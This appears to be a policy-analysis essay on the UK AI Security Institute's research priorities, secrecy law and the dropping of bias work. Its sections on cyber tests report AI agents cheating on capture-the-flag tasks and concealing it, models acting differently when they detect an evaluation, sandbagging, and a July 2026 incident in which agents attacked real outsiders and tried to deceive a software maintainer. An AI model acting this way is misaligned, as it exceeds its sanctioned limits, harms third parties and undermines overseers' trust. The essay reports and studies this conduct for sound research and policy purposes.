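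Sorting the posts involves judgement, and some of the choices change the counts substantially. Six of the 18 posts on alignment, autonomy and control are about agents that broke the rules of cyber tests, or about what agents can learn about or do to the sealed environments they run in. Counting all six as cyber work would give 15 posts on cyber and 12 on alignment, autonomy and control. AISI published a good deal on both subjects under either count.

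Only five of the posts from before the name change were about one of the four specific subjects, too few to show whether alignment's share rose or fell when the name changed. Most of the others announced partnerships, reported progress or explained testing methods, as one would expect from an institute in its first year.

The timing of the cyber posts gives critics more support. All nine appeared between late February and late July 2026, when Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, was interim director. AISI published no post mainly about cyber attack in the year after its renaming. Its published work therefore shifted toward cyber attack under Beaumont, although its written agenda did not change.

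AISI found that, over the same period, the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Seven of the nine posts measured what models could do, and only one named the NCSC as a partner. AISI also published seven posts on alignment, autonomy and control in that time, including one on whether models would sabotage safety research. Beaumont may have encouraged the cyber work, but a director from a university would also have had good reasons to do so.

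Counting blog posts is a poor way to measure effort, because a partnership notice counts as much as a year-long experiment and a single post can cover many papers. AISI (2025), for example, used one post to announce ten papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control. The count may especially understate theoretical work, since none of the 18 posts is mainly about AISI's own mathematical research on honesty.

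Secrecy probably makes the count of blog posts understate AISI's work on misuse, perhaps by a lot. A method for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon is more sensitive than an alignment theorem about debate, so AISI is more likely to withhold it. The only two posts that AISI labelled as chemical or biological research appeared in October 2026, although it had been testing models in those fields since at least May 2024.

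Beaumont wrote that AISI had "deepened" its cyber, chemical-biological and alignment tests in 2025, so by his account all three grew together. This evidence does not depend on how posts are sorted, but a director has an interest in describing growth everywhere, and he gave no figures for each area.

### Money for alignment, and the Canadian projects

Grants are easier to count than staff time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside researchers through a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and the latest total for the programme in the institute's list of updates is still £27 million. That includes partners' money, so it should not all be counted as part of AISI's own annual budget.

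AISI offered grants of up to £200,000 per project for research on "systemic safety", which concerns AI's effects on society and essential systems. It made 20 awards, so the programme can have cost at most about £4 million if AISI kept to that limit. The Alignment Project's funding is more than six times as large. If AISI's security partners were keeping money from alignment research, AISI would be unlikely to build its largest known grant programme around it.

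Outside grants cannot fully replace research inside AISI, because AISI staff can get early access to models and sensitive information that university researchers may never see. A critic could reasonably worry that alignment research was moving out to universities while staff doing secret testing kept the best access, and the published figures are not enough to rule this out.

Canada's known contribution to joint alignment funding with Britain is much smaller. At C$1 million, it equals 2% of the Canadian institute's five-year budget.

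The government chooses the projects in one of the Canadian institute's two research streams, and academics propose those in the other. Judging by the named projects, problems with an adversary are not concentrated in the government's stream, as they should be if government involvement favoured them. The National Research Council's work for the government includes deepfake detection, which usually involves someone trying to deceive, but also safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous agents, which need not involve an adversary. The academics' projects on misinformation and fake evidence in court also involve an adversary, while those on human values and minority dialects do not.

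The main difference is that the academics' stream contains more about values, courts and language, while the government's contains more about testing and engineering. The government has named only some of its thirteen projects and has not published their separate budgets, so a large cyber project could change this comparison.

### Cheating in cyber tests

Some of AISI's most useful evidence about alignment has come from cyber tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined whether models follow the rules when breaking them would help them complete a task.

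In these tests a model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated computer network. The model must hack to succeed, but each task has rules about what it may attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, which AISI defined as reaching the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task or that the rules prohibited. Searching the internet for the answer could count, as could attacking the computer that ran the test.

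AISI used another AI model to check the full record of each attempt for cheating. Researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its output with examples they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because it could still miss cases, AISI treated its results as lower bounds.

All five models cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported the rates over 475 attempts by each:

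| Model | Developer | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The highest rate corresponds to about 67 attempts and the lowest to about 37. Differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, matter a good deal.

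When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

The study measured whether models respect limits that people have set, which is an alignment question, using tests AISI had built to study cyber attack. A strict division of staff into "misuse" and "alignment" would therefore misdescribe the work. The results do not show that the models were plotting anything, since they often described the forbidden action as allowed, and AISI accepted that some may have misunderstood the rules. The same rates also may not apply to ordinary office work, because it is unusual to ask a model to break into one computer but not the one next to it.

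### Models that suspect a test

Models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Alignment tests are meant to show how a model will behave in actual use. If a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, it can pass and still behave badly once deployed.

A model can also consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) described how Anthropic tried to allow for this with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during automated behaviour tests and found that they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness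 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative.

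AISI has made the wider problem a research priority. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a May 2026 report that drew on 25 interviews with experts about how people's ability to check on AI systems might decline. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. That paper and the post introducing it, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), both contain the words "Alignment is not solved".

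People who test for misuse also need this alignment research. A model that recognises a test of its hacking skills might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a paper on ten ways of detecting sandbagging, dated December 2025, when Beaumont was director. Even a signals agency that wanted AISI only to be good at measuring cyber attack would have a reason to want this research done.

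### The July 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the test, a hacking challenge in simulated networks, 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' full ability, staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

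The problem occurred mostly in one model, Mythos 5, which misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

AISI (2026) treated the agents' attacks on outsiders as a failure of alignment, which it defined to include respecting the limits a model has been given. The attacks were not misuse in the usual sense, because no person had asked for them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to understand the failure. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers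 found similar results in other companies' models.

Here the model's belief that nothing was real seems to have served as a reason, or perhaps an excuse, for behaving worse. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model which suspects a test will behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

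One interpretation of the incident is that critics are wrong to set misuse testing against research on loss of control, because the two overlap so much. A cyber test produced what AISI called its clearest view yet of autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. AISI filed its report under a single category, "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". By late September it had based a new alignment test on the episode, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than the company's earlier models.

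Another interpretation is that AISI pursued cyber testing without taking enough account of its own alignment research. The dates support this, as AISI published its cheating study on 21 July and the agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. In the study, AISI described a model that, faced with an impossible task, had used a service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI warned that a single attempt of this kind could do significant harm. It responded to that earlier case by strengthening its own systems, which held in July, but people outside AISI had no such protection.

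AISI's account of its failings supports this conclusion. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, so the actions went on for up to three days before a general security alarm revealed them. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

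The two interpretations are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Cyber and alignment research overlap, and before July AISI had not connected them well enough. Anyone who tests a powerful agent's hacking ability is also testing whether it stays within limits, whether they intend to or not. A cyber team therefore needs people who expect the model to break the rules. Moving such people from alignment to cyber capability tests would leave an institute worse at both.

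The carelessness seems common across the field, so it does not follow that GCHQ was to blame. Companies made similar mistakes without a signals agency's help, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber tests that a single evaluation partner had built. In those cases someone had connected the model to the internet by mistake and told it that it was in a simulation with no connection. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, which makes its decision easier to criticise, but it said that this was common among evaluators.

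The NCSC's known involvement came afterwards, when AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with the NCSC's support, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. The NCSC was helping to contain an AI system that had acted without a human attacker, although critics expect the agency to favour problems that involve one.

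## Bias, free expression and other harms to society

Critics who say that security has taken priority over social questions can cite a letter from a minister. On 24 February 2025, ten days after AISI changed its name, Kyle told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Bias here means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Kyle said his own department was dealing with these issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

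In his written statement of the same day, which UK Parliament published, he said a little more softly that AISI's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This makes research on bias sound like ruling on political disputes. Some of it does involve contested judgements, but a researcher can count how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women, and how often it wrongly rejects men, without settling any of them.

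### What the government had planned

In its 2023 plan for the institute, DSIT listed social harms as a subject for tests. It expected to do some of the testing after companies had released their models, using data on how people used them and reports of things going wrong. It suggested that AISI might build tools to search training data for bias, find ways to stop personalised assistants from confining people to views they already hold, and help set up a process for the public to report harm. Most of the plan's social topics have survived in some form, but bias has not.

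| Topic | Position in AISI's agenda since May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept, as part of human influence |
| Psychological effects | Kept, including emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Effects on democracy | Partly kept, through studies of persuasion and of voters |
| Privacy | No risk area of its own |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Removed |
| Job disruption and overreliance on AI | Added in 2025 |

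Freedom of speech is missing from the table because the 2023 plan did not include it. The plan's closest topics were disinformation and trust in institutions. Kyle was therefore ruling out something AISI had never promised to study, which is further evidence that the change was mainly political.

### Two opposite complaints

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, said ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope and might leave a range of harms unaddressed. The government had earlier promised to tackle those harms through AISI, and he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, worried about who would examine the data that companies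 use to train models. He thought that if the government stopped asking about that data, the most powerful internet platforms would make decisions about it out of public view.

In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that dropping bias changed little because AISI had always been mainly about extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. She instead criticised AISI for keeping such a narrow focus. She would have turned it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

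Birtwistle was right about the promise, since Rishi Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Bhatti seems closer to the truth about the research. In AISI's list of its posts, no title or one-line summary mentions bias, discrimination or fairness, even among those from before the renaming. One-line summaries can omit a good deal, and the early posts on testing methods could easily have included an example of a biased answer, but a large bias programme would probably have appeared somewhere in the list. Ministers therefore seem to have cancelled planned work more than existing research.

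These three people all blamed the government, not GCHQ. Bhatti thought AISI had been too narrow since it was founded under Sunak.

### What AISI still studies

AISI's best-known social research is a study of political persuasion, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. In a typical trial, a person talked with a model that tried to change their mind about an issue. The researchers then compared that person's views with those of people who had not had the conversation. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person.

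Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a model that was 51% more persuasive would move it by about 15. Model size and the use of personal information mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers also checked 466,769 claims the models had made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

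A security official would have reason to want this study, since a hostile state could use such a model on voters. But much of AISI's other work does not fit the suspicion that it kept only the social topics with a possible attacker. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. In April it reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how readily models tell them what they want to hear (sycophancy). An earlier study looked at whether chatbots inform or misinform voters who use them to look up political questions.

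In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. AISI based it on the ways real users try to find out whether they are dealing with a machine, and it covers text and speech in five languages. Disclosure matters for fraud, because a scammer may want an AI with a cloned voice to insist that it is human. It matters just as much to a lonely person who has been confiding in a companion app, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

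All of this work except the voter study, which dates from September 2025, came out while Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, was interim director. Some of it surely began before he arrived. But if he wanted AISI to stop studying society, he did not keep these projects from being published.

AISI has kept a fair amount of research on how chatbots affect the people who talk to them, but has little visible research on what happens to people when others use AI to judge them. The persuasion, disclosure, sycophancy, voter and productivity studies all deal with the person using an AI system, while discrimination often happens to someone who is not using it. A job applicant or benefit claimant may never see the system that sorted their file, or know that it exists.

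### The systemic safety grants

AISI also pays outside researchers to study AI's effects on society through its systemic safety grants. According to Say's *AI Safety Institute pledges £8.5 million for research projects*, the programme had £8.5 million, part of it for a first round of small awards and the rest for later phases. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* described the first awards as exploratory and promised to invite more substantial proposals. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gave the first phase's goals as understanding the risks in key sectors, building a community of researchers and identifying remedies that later phases could promote.

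AISI announced the 20 first-round awards in April 2025, after the renaming, so the programme survived the change of name. But AISI's list of posts shows no second round in the almost nineteen months that followed. The first round cost at most about £4 million, which leaves at least £4.5 million of the original sum with no publicly visible use. AISI may have spent it under another heading, such as its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, which includes research on societal resilience. Over the same period, its much larger grant programme for alignment grew. The stalled grants are better evidence that social research became a lower priority than anything in AISI's written agenda, but at least in the published grant figures, it was alignment that gained, not cyber security.

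In Canada, at least three of the twelve projects in CIFAR's stream (25%) are mainly about harm to society. They cover misinformation, fake court evidence and minority dialects. About 11% of AISI's posts after the renaming were on influence and society, or 17% excluding posts on methods and general news. The gap in percentages is weak evidence, because posts and grants differ and the Canadian numbers are tiny. The dialect project matters more, because it is research on bias funded by a national AI safety institute. The institute may have funded it because academics chose the topics, or because no Canadian minister had ruled out work on bias.

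### A biased system with no attacker

Security work usually starts by asking who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get it and what would stop them. This works well against burglars and hostile states, but it can miss discrimination altogether.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and stops payment on those claims while staff investigate. It has 100,000 claimants, and 2% of them are cheating. Group B, a tenth of the total, consists of people who were born abroad. In the past, investigators checked this group more often and so recorded more fraud in it, although its members cheat no more than anyone else. The system learned from those records. (All the numbers are invented.)

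| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,440 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,646 | 1,176 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 3% | 12% |

The system catches 80% of the fraud in each group and is right about almost 96% of all claims. But an honest person in Group B is four times as likely to lose their payments as an honest person in Group A, and nearly nine in ten of the people it flags in Group B have done nothing wrong. A security team would check whether cheats can learn the rules and avoid them, whether an outsider can alter the records, and whether anyone can steal claimants' details, and the system could pass all three tests.

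Nobody attacked the fraud-detection system, and it did what its operators asked. The security team treats dishonest claimants as the only adversary, so it counts a false alarm as some wasted staff time. To find bias, someone has to compare the system's errors across groups, which requires first suspecting that the groups might differ.

Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" does apply to the next step. The office could demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone in Group B. That would wrongly flag fewer honest people but would probably also miss more cheats in that group, and somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Politicians are better placed than a testing institute to make that choice, but they can't make it sensibly until somebody has measured the errors.

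In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Great Britain's equality regulator, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about errors by two AI systems that public bodies had used (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases the person had not permanently left. Some had flown out and come home overland through Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Her other example was a face-matching system on the police national database, which a Home Office report had found to give false matches for black women up to 9.9% of the time.

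Defenders of AISI's narrower scope can reasonably reply that AISI tests frontier models, while a benefits office is more likely to use a specialised tool that AISI would never see. In 2023, however, DSIT had defined the institute's scope to include specialised systems with a high potential for harm. Security methods can also start from a harm rather than an attacker. AISI's team on autonomous systems uses fault tree analysis, and an analyst could put "thousands of honest people lose their income" at the top of such a tree. The findings depend on which disasters the institute agrees to consider, and ministers had excluded this one.

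### Who took up bias instead

Kyle's defence was that other people were doing the work, but the Fairness Innovation Challenge was small, with up to £400,000 for all its projects together. It was not new either. The government had opened it in October 2023, when AISI was also supposed to study bias. The department that Kyle said would handle bias no longer exists.

At the February hearing, a committee member asked three regulators which of them was best placed to deal with bias in AI. Stephenson replied that the EHRC had strong powers to gather evidence and could examine the data behind a system, but that its capacity was limited. Its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' needs for AI work before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC. The commission does support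 individual cases, including that of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. She said he could not have afforded to go to court without that help.

William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said the office had published guidance on bias and would soon be able to make companies pay for technical reports on their systems. He also said that privacy law requires organisations to collect as little personal data as they can, but a system trained on less data can be more biased.

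Regulators cover speech and misinformation even less. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom could act on misleading or discriminatory content if it was criminal or fell under the rules that protect children. Parliament chose to leave other legal disinformation out of Ofcom's remit, and Breeze knew of no other British body that regulates it. He also said that Ofcom worked closely with AISI's "societal harms unit", since Ofcom has no powers over the models themselves. AISI was therefore giving Ofcom insight that it could not get by itself. AISI is less likely to do the same for the EHRC, because bias is outside its scope.

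Three weeks later Onwurah pressed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on who was looking at the problem as a whole. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he had not seen any single review of where the law on AI falls short. The government had found and acted on a gap in online safety, but each department, including the benefits department, was responsible for its own ethics. On discrimination, he said he hoped the equalities regulator was looking at harm from AI as well as from other causes. The regulator had told the same committee that it lacked the money to do more.

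Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly described the law as patchy and confused in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee wrote that the government had taken important steps on some risks, "especially around national security", and that the risks to rights were particularly acute for minorities. The public sector already uses AI to detect benefit fraud, as Rijo noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

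The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also pointed out that regulators cannot test AI systems before their release or block dangerous ones. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline had passed with no commitments.

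Birtwistle's worry has held up fairly well. Regulators do some work on bias and have real legal powers. But ministers took the subject away from a well-funded institute and left it to bodies that say they are short of money, which does harm whether or not GCHQ wanted it.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Under the 2023 plan, AISI's social evaluations were to build on research from bodies including the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 Kyle told the institute to change direction as well.

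The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that the minister, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's leaders that national security should be at the core of its work, and suggested overhauling the leadership team. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted the letter as saying that non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented". The pressure may have started earlier. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that staff had accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw the institute's funding unless it did more defence research. That is an allegation, but the letter and the institute's agreement in August to "step up" its defence work are not in doubt.

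The institute did not give in completely. Its chair, Doug Gurr, wrote that defence should not be its "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. In early September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation, which Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) linked to staff unrest over job cuts and scrapped projects. Kyle lost the science brief in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute seemed set to carry on with the change.

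Computer Weekly reported that the institute had taken 78 projects off its books, though not all were cancelled. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* reported that the institute would close some projects, complete others and spin others out to continue elsewhere. The institute had also begun reorganising before Kyle wrote, so some of the 78 might have gone anyway. No public breakdown shows how many dealt with fairness or other social questions. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, October 2025) describes a new research programme that covers health and the environment as well as defence and national security.

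This is a stronger case for critics of security influence than AISI's renaming, because the change was large and openly favoured defence and intelligence. GCHQ had been a research partner of the institute for years, which gave it a channel for influence, and it could plausibly gain from more intelligence research there. But none of these press accounts reports that GCHQ or any other signals agency took part in the decision. They describe written demands from Kyle, the minister, at a time when the government wanted more defence research and better value from an institute it funded. On this evidence, Kyle redirected the Turing Institute, but it is unknown whether anyone at GCHQ had asked him to.

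## Classification, confidentiality and public accountability

AISI may withhold a result because it contains state secrets, because a company supplied the information in confidence, or because publishing it would help someone carry out an attack. Only the first reason clearly involves GCHQ, but critics who say signals agencies bring secrecy into public research often attribute everything AISI leaves out to its ties to GCHQ.

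The government also gives unclear reasons for withholding information. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), answered that the government gave no running commentary on this "due to commercial and security sensitivities". That could mean OpenAI wanted to keep a launch date quiet, or that the NCSC wanted to protect a source.

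Officials have not always kept to this policy. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered in September 2026 that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before. OpenAI may well have agreed to the disclosure, in which case the silence in January probably had more to do with companies' consent than with national security.

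### Three reasons for withholding a result

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help someone break into a power station. The full report contains an NCSC account of how a foreign group attacked such a station, the model's name and launch date, and the exact prompts that got past its safeguards. GCHQ would want to keep the NCSC's account secret, possibly for decades, because it might reveal how Britain watches the group. The developer would want to hide the name and date, but only until the launch. Almost everyone would want to hold back the prompts until the developer had blocked them.

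| | State secrets | Commercial confidence | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can agree to publication | The agency or department the information came from | The company | Whoever holds the details, usually AISI and the developer |
| Usual duration | Decades | Until launch, or while rivals could profit | Until someone repairs the flaw, if anyone can |
| Main exemptions in British law | Section 23 (security bodies) and section 24 (national security) | Section 41 (confidences) and section 43 (commercial interests) | Sections 24, 31 (crime) and 38 (health and safety) |
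| Whether the public interest can outweigh secrecy | Not under section 23, except for some historical records | Yes, though under section 41 only as a defence to a claim for breach of confidence | Yes |

In all these disputes, requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law on access to official information, and then appeal to a tribunal. The exemption determines what the ICO and the tribunal can decide. If only the company has the information, requesters cannot use this route, because the law covers public bodies.

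Private agreements can also limit what testers publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms under which OpenAI's outside evaluators could publish without the company's approval if the model had already been released and they had tested the released version independently.

AISI also keeps some information secret for a reason unrelated to intelligence agencies or companies, because a test loses its value once a model has been trained on the answers. It explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. For a set of hacking tests that spring, it used 95 public challenges and ten private ones written by experts, in case the public ones had appeared in the models' training data. AISI needed the private challenges to check whether memorised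 answers explained the models' scores. They probably did not, since the models did about as well on both sets.

### Section 23

Under Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can ask a public body for information. The body must confirm whether it has the information and hand it over, unless an exemption applies. The Act does not cover GCHQ, but it does cover the department that contains AISI. Section 23 protects the agencies' information when such a department holds it.

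Under section 23(1), information is exempt when a body on the Act's list "directly or indirectly supplied" it to the department, or when it "relates to" one of those bodies. The list includes GCHQ, MI5, MI6, the special forces and the National Crime Agency. It also includes Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so section 23 also covers its information.

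The section 23 exemption depends on whether information came from a listed body or relates to one, not on whether it is classified. An unclassified GCHQ email about the date of a meeting may therefore be exempt. A secret paper from defence scientists is exempt under section 23 only if it meets the same test, though a department could still withhold it under another exemption.

Section 23 is an "absolute" exemption, which means it applies regardless of the public interest in releasing the information. The Upper Tribunal's *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024) explains that other exemptions generally apply only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. According to the ICO's guidance for public bodies, *Section 23*, a department does not have to show that disclosure would do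 harm.

A dispute over the tax authority's use of AI shows how much weighing openness against harm can matter. Thomas Elsbury asked about its use of generative AI, and the authority would neither confirm nor deny that it held the information. He argued, among other things, that companies had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning, which looked as though AI had helped to write them. He won without a lawyer in the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the judges thought the need for openness outweighed the speculative harm the authority had described. Section 23 would not have allowed them to weigh the two.

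### How section 23 could reach AISI's files

AISI is not on the list of security bodies, so its research is not exempt simply because AISI did it. But the ICO interprets "relates to" broadly, and the exemption still applies to information after it has been passed to another organisation. An NCSC note to AISI about attacks on power companies would clearly be exempt, and the parts of an AISI test that reproduced the note's contents would probably be exempt too.

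It is less certain that section 23 covers the test scores. The ICO accepts that information can be too remotely connected to a security body for the exemption to apply, and it expects departments to separate exempt material from the rest. It cites a case about legal advice on a drone strike in Syria, in which the Upper Tribunal decided that section 23 did not cover some of the legal analysis, even though security bodies had an interest in it. The government could still withhold that analysis under other exemptions. By the Tribunal's reasoning, a table of scores that did not reveal the NCSC's information might fall outside section 23, even if an NCSC warning had prompted the test.

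Departments can also refuse to say whether they hold information if either answer would reveal something about a security body. The ICO's example is a request to the Home Office for MI5-style files on a "Mr X", where either answer would reveal whether he had been investigated. Departments can do this only if there is a realistic possibility that a security body was involved, so the Cabinet Office could not use section 23 to avoid confirming a meeting with supermarkets about competition.

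Under these rules, any advice GCHQ gave Peter Kyle before the renaming of February 2025 would be exempt from disclosure, however much the public might gain from reading it, and his department could probably refuse to confirm that it existed. The rules could therefore explain why, as defenders point out, no such advice has come to light.

Challenging a refusal is also hard. In straightforward cases the ICO may accept a written explanation from a senior official who has seen the papers, though it can insist on seeing them itself. A minister can also sign a certificate that is conclusive unless a separate appeal overturns it. In an earlier section 23 case against the Cabinet Office, the Information Rights Tribunal acknowledged that the requester, Mr Gradwick, had to argue his case without seeing the documents in dispute. Tribunals try to reduce this disadvantage. In *Mr Peter Wilson v The Information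 Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal criticised a lower tribunal for giving an appellant a summary of the secret material only after dismissing his appeal.

The absolute protection weakens after 20 years, but only for historical records that have reached the public archives, so papers from 2025 will keep it until at least the mid-2040s. Some may not reach the archives on time, because a 2021 legal instrument allows departments to keep security and intelligence records without declaring which ones. The National Archives cited section 23 when it refused a request for papers on how the government had drafted this instrument (*Drafting and adoption of the Security and Intelligence Instrument*). The National Archives is a civilian body, so AISI's civilian status would not stop its department from using the exemption.

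### Canada's law

Canada has no close equivalent of section 23. Its Access to Information Act covers CSE itself, along with the industry ministry and the National Research Council, which carry out the government's share of the Canadian institute's work. Under section 15, officials may refuse to release information if they could reasonably expect disclosure to injure international affairs, the defence of Canada or its allies, or efforts against hostile activities. Officials therefore can't withhold a document under this section just because it came from CSE, and they may release information even when they expect harm.

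Section 13 is much closer to the British rule. It requires officials to refuse to release information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government agrees to the release or has already published the information. If GCHQ sent the Canadian institute a warning through a Five Eyes channel, the Canadian government could not decide on its own to release it. If the information-sharing agreement that Britain and Canada announced in October 2026 leads to many such warnings, it could put the release of more of the institute's files under foreign control.

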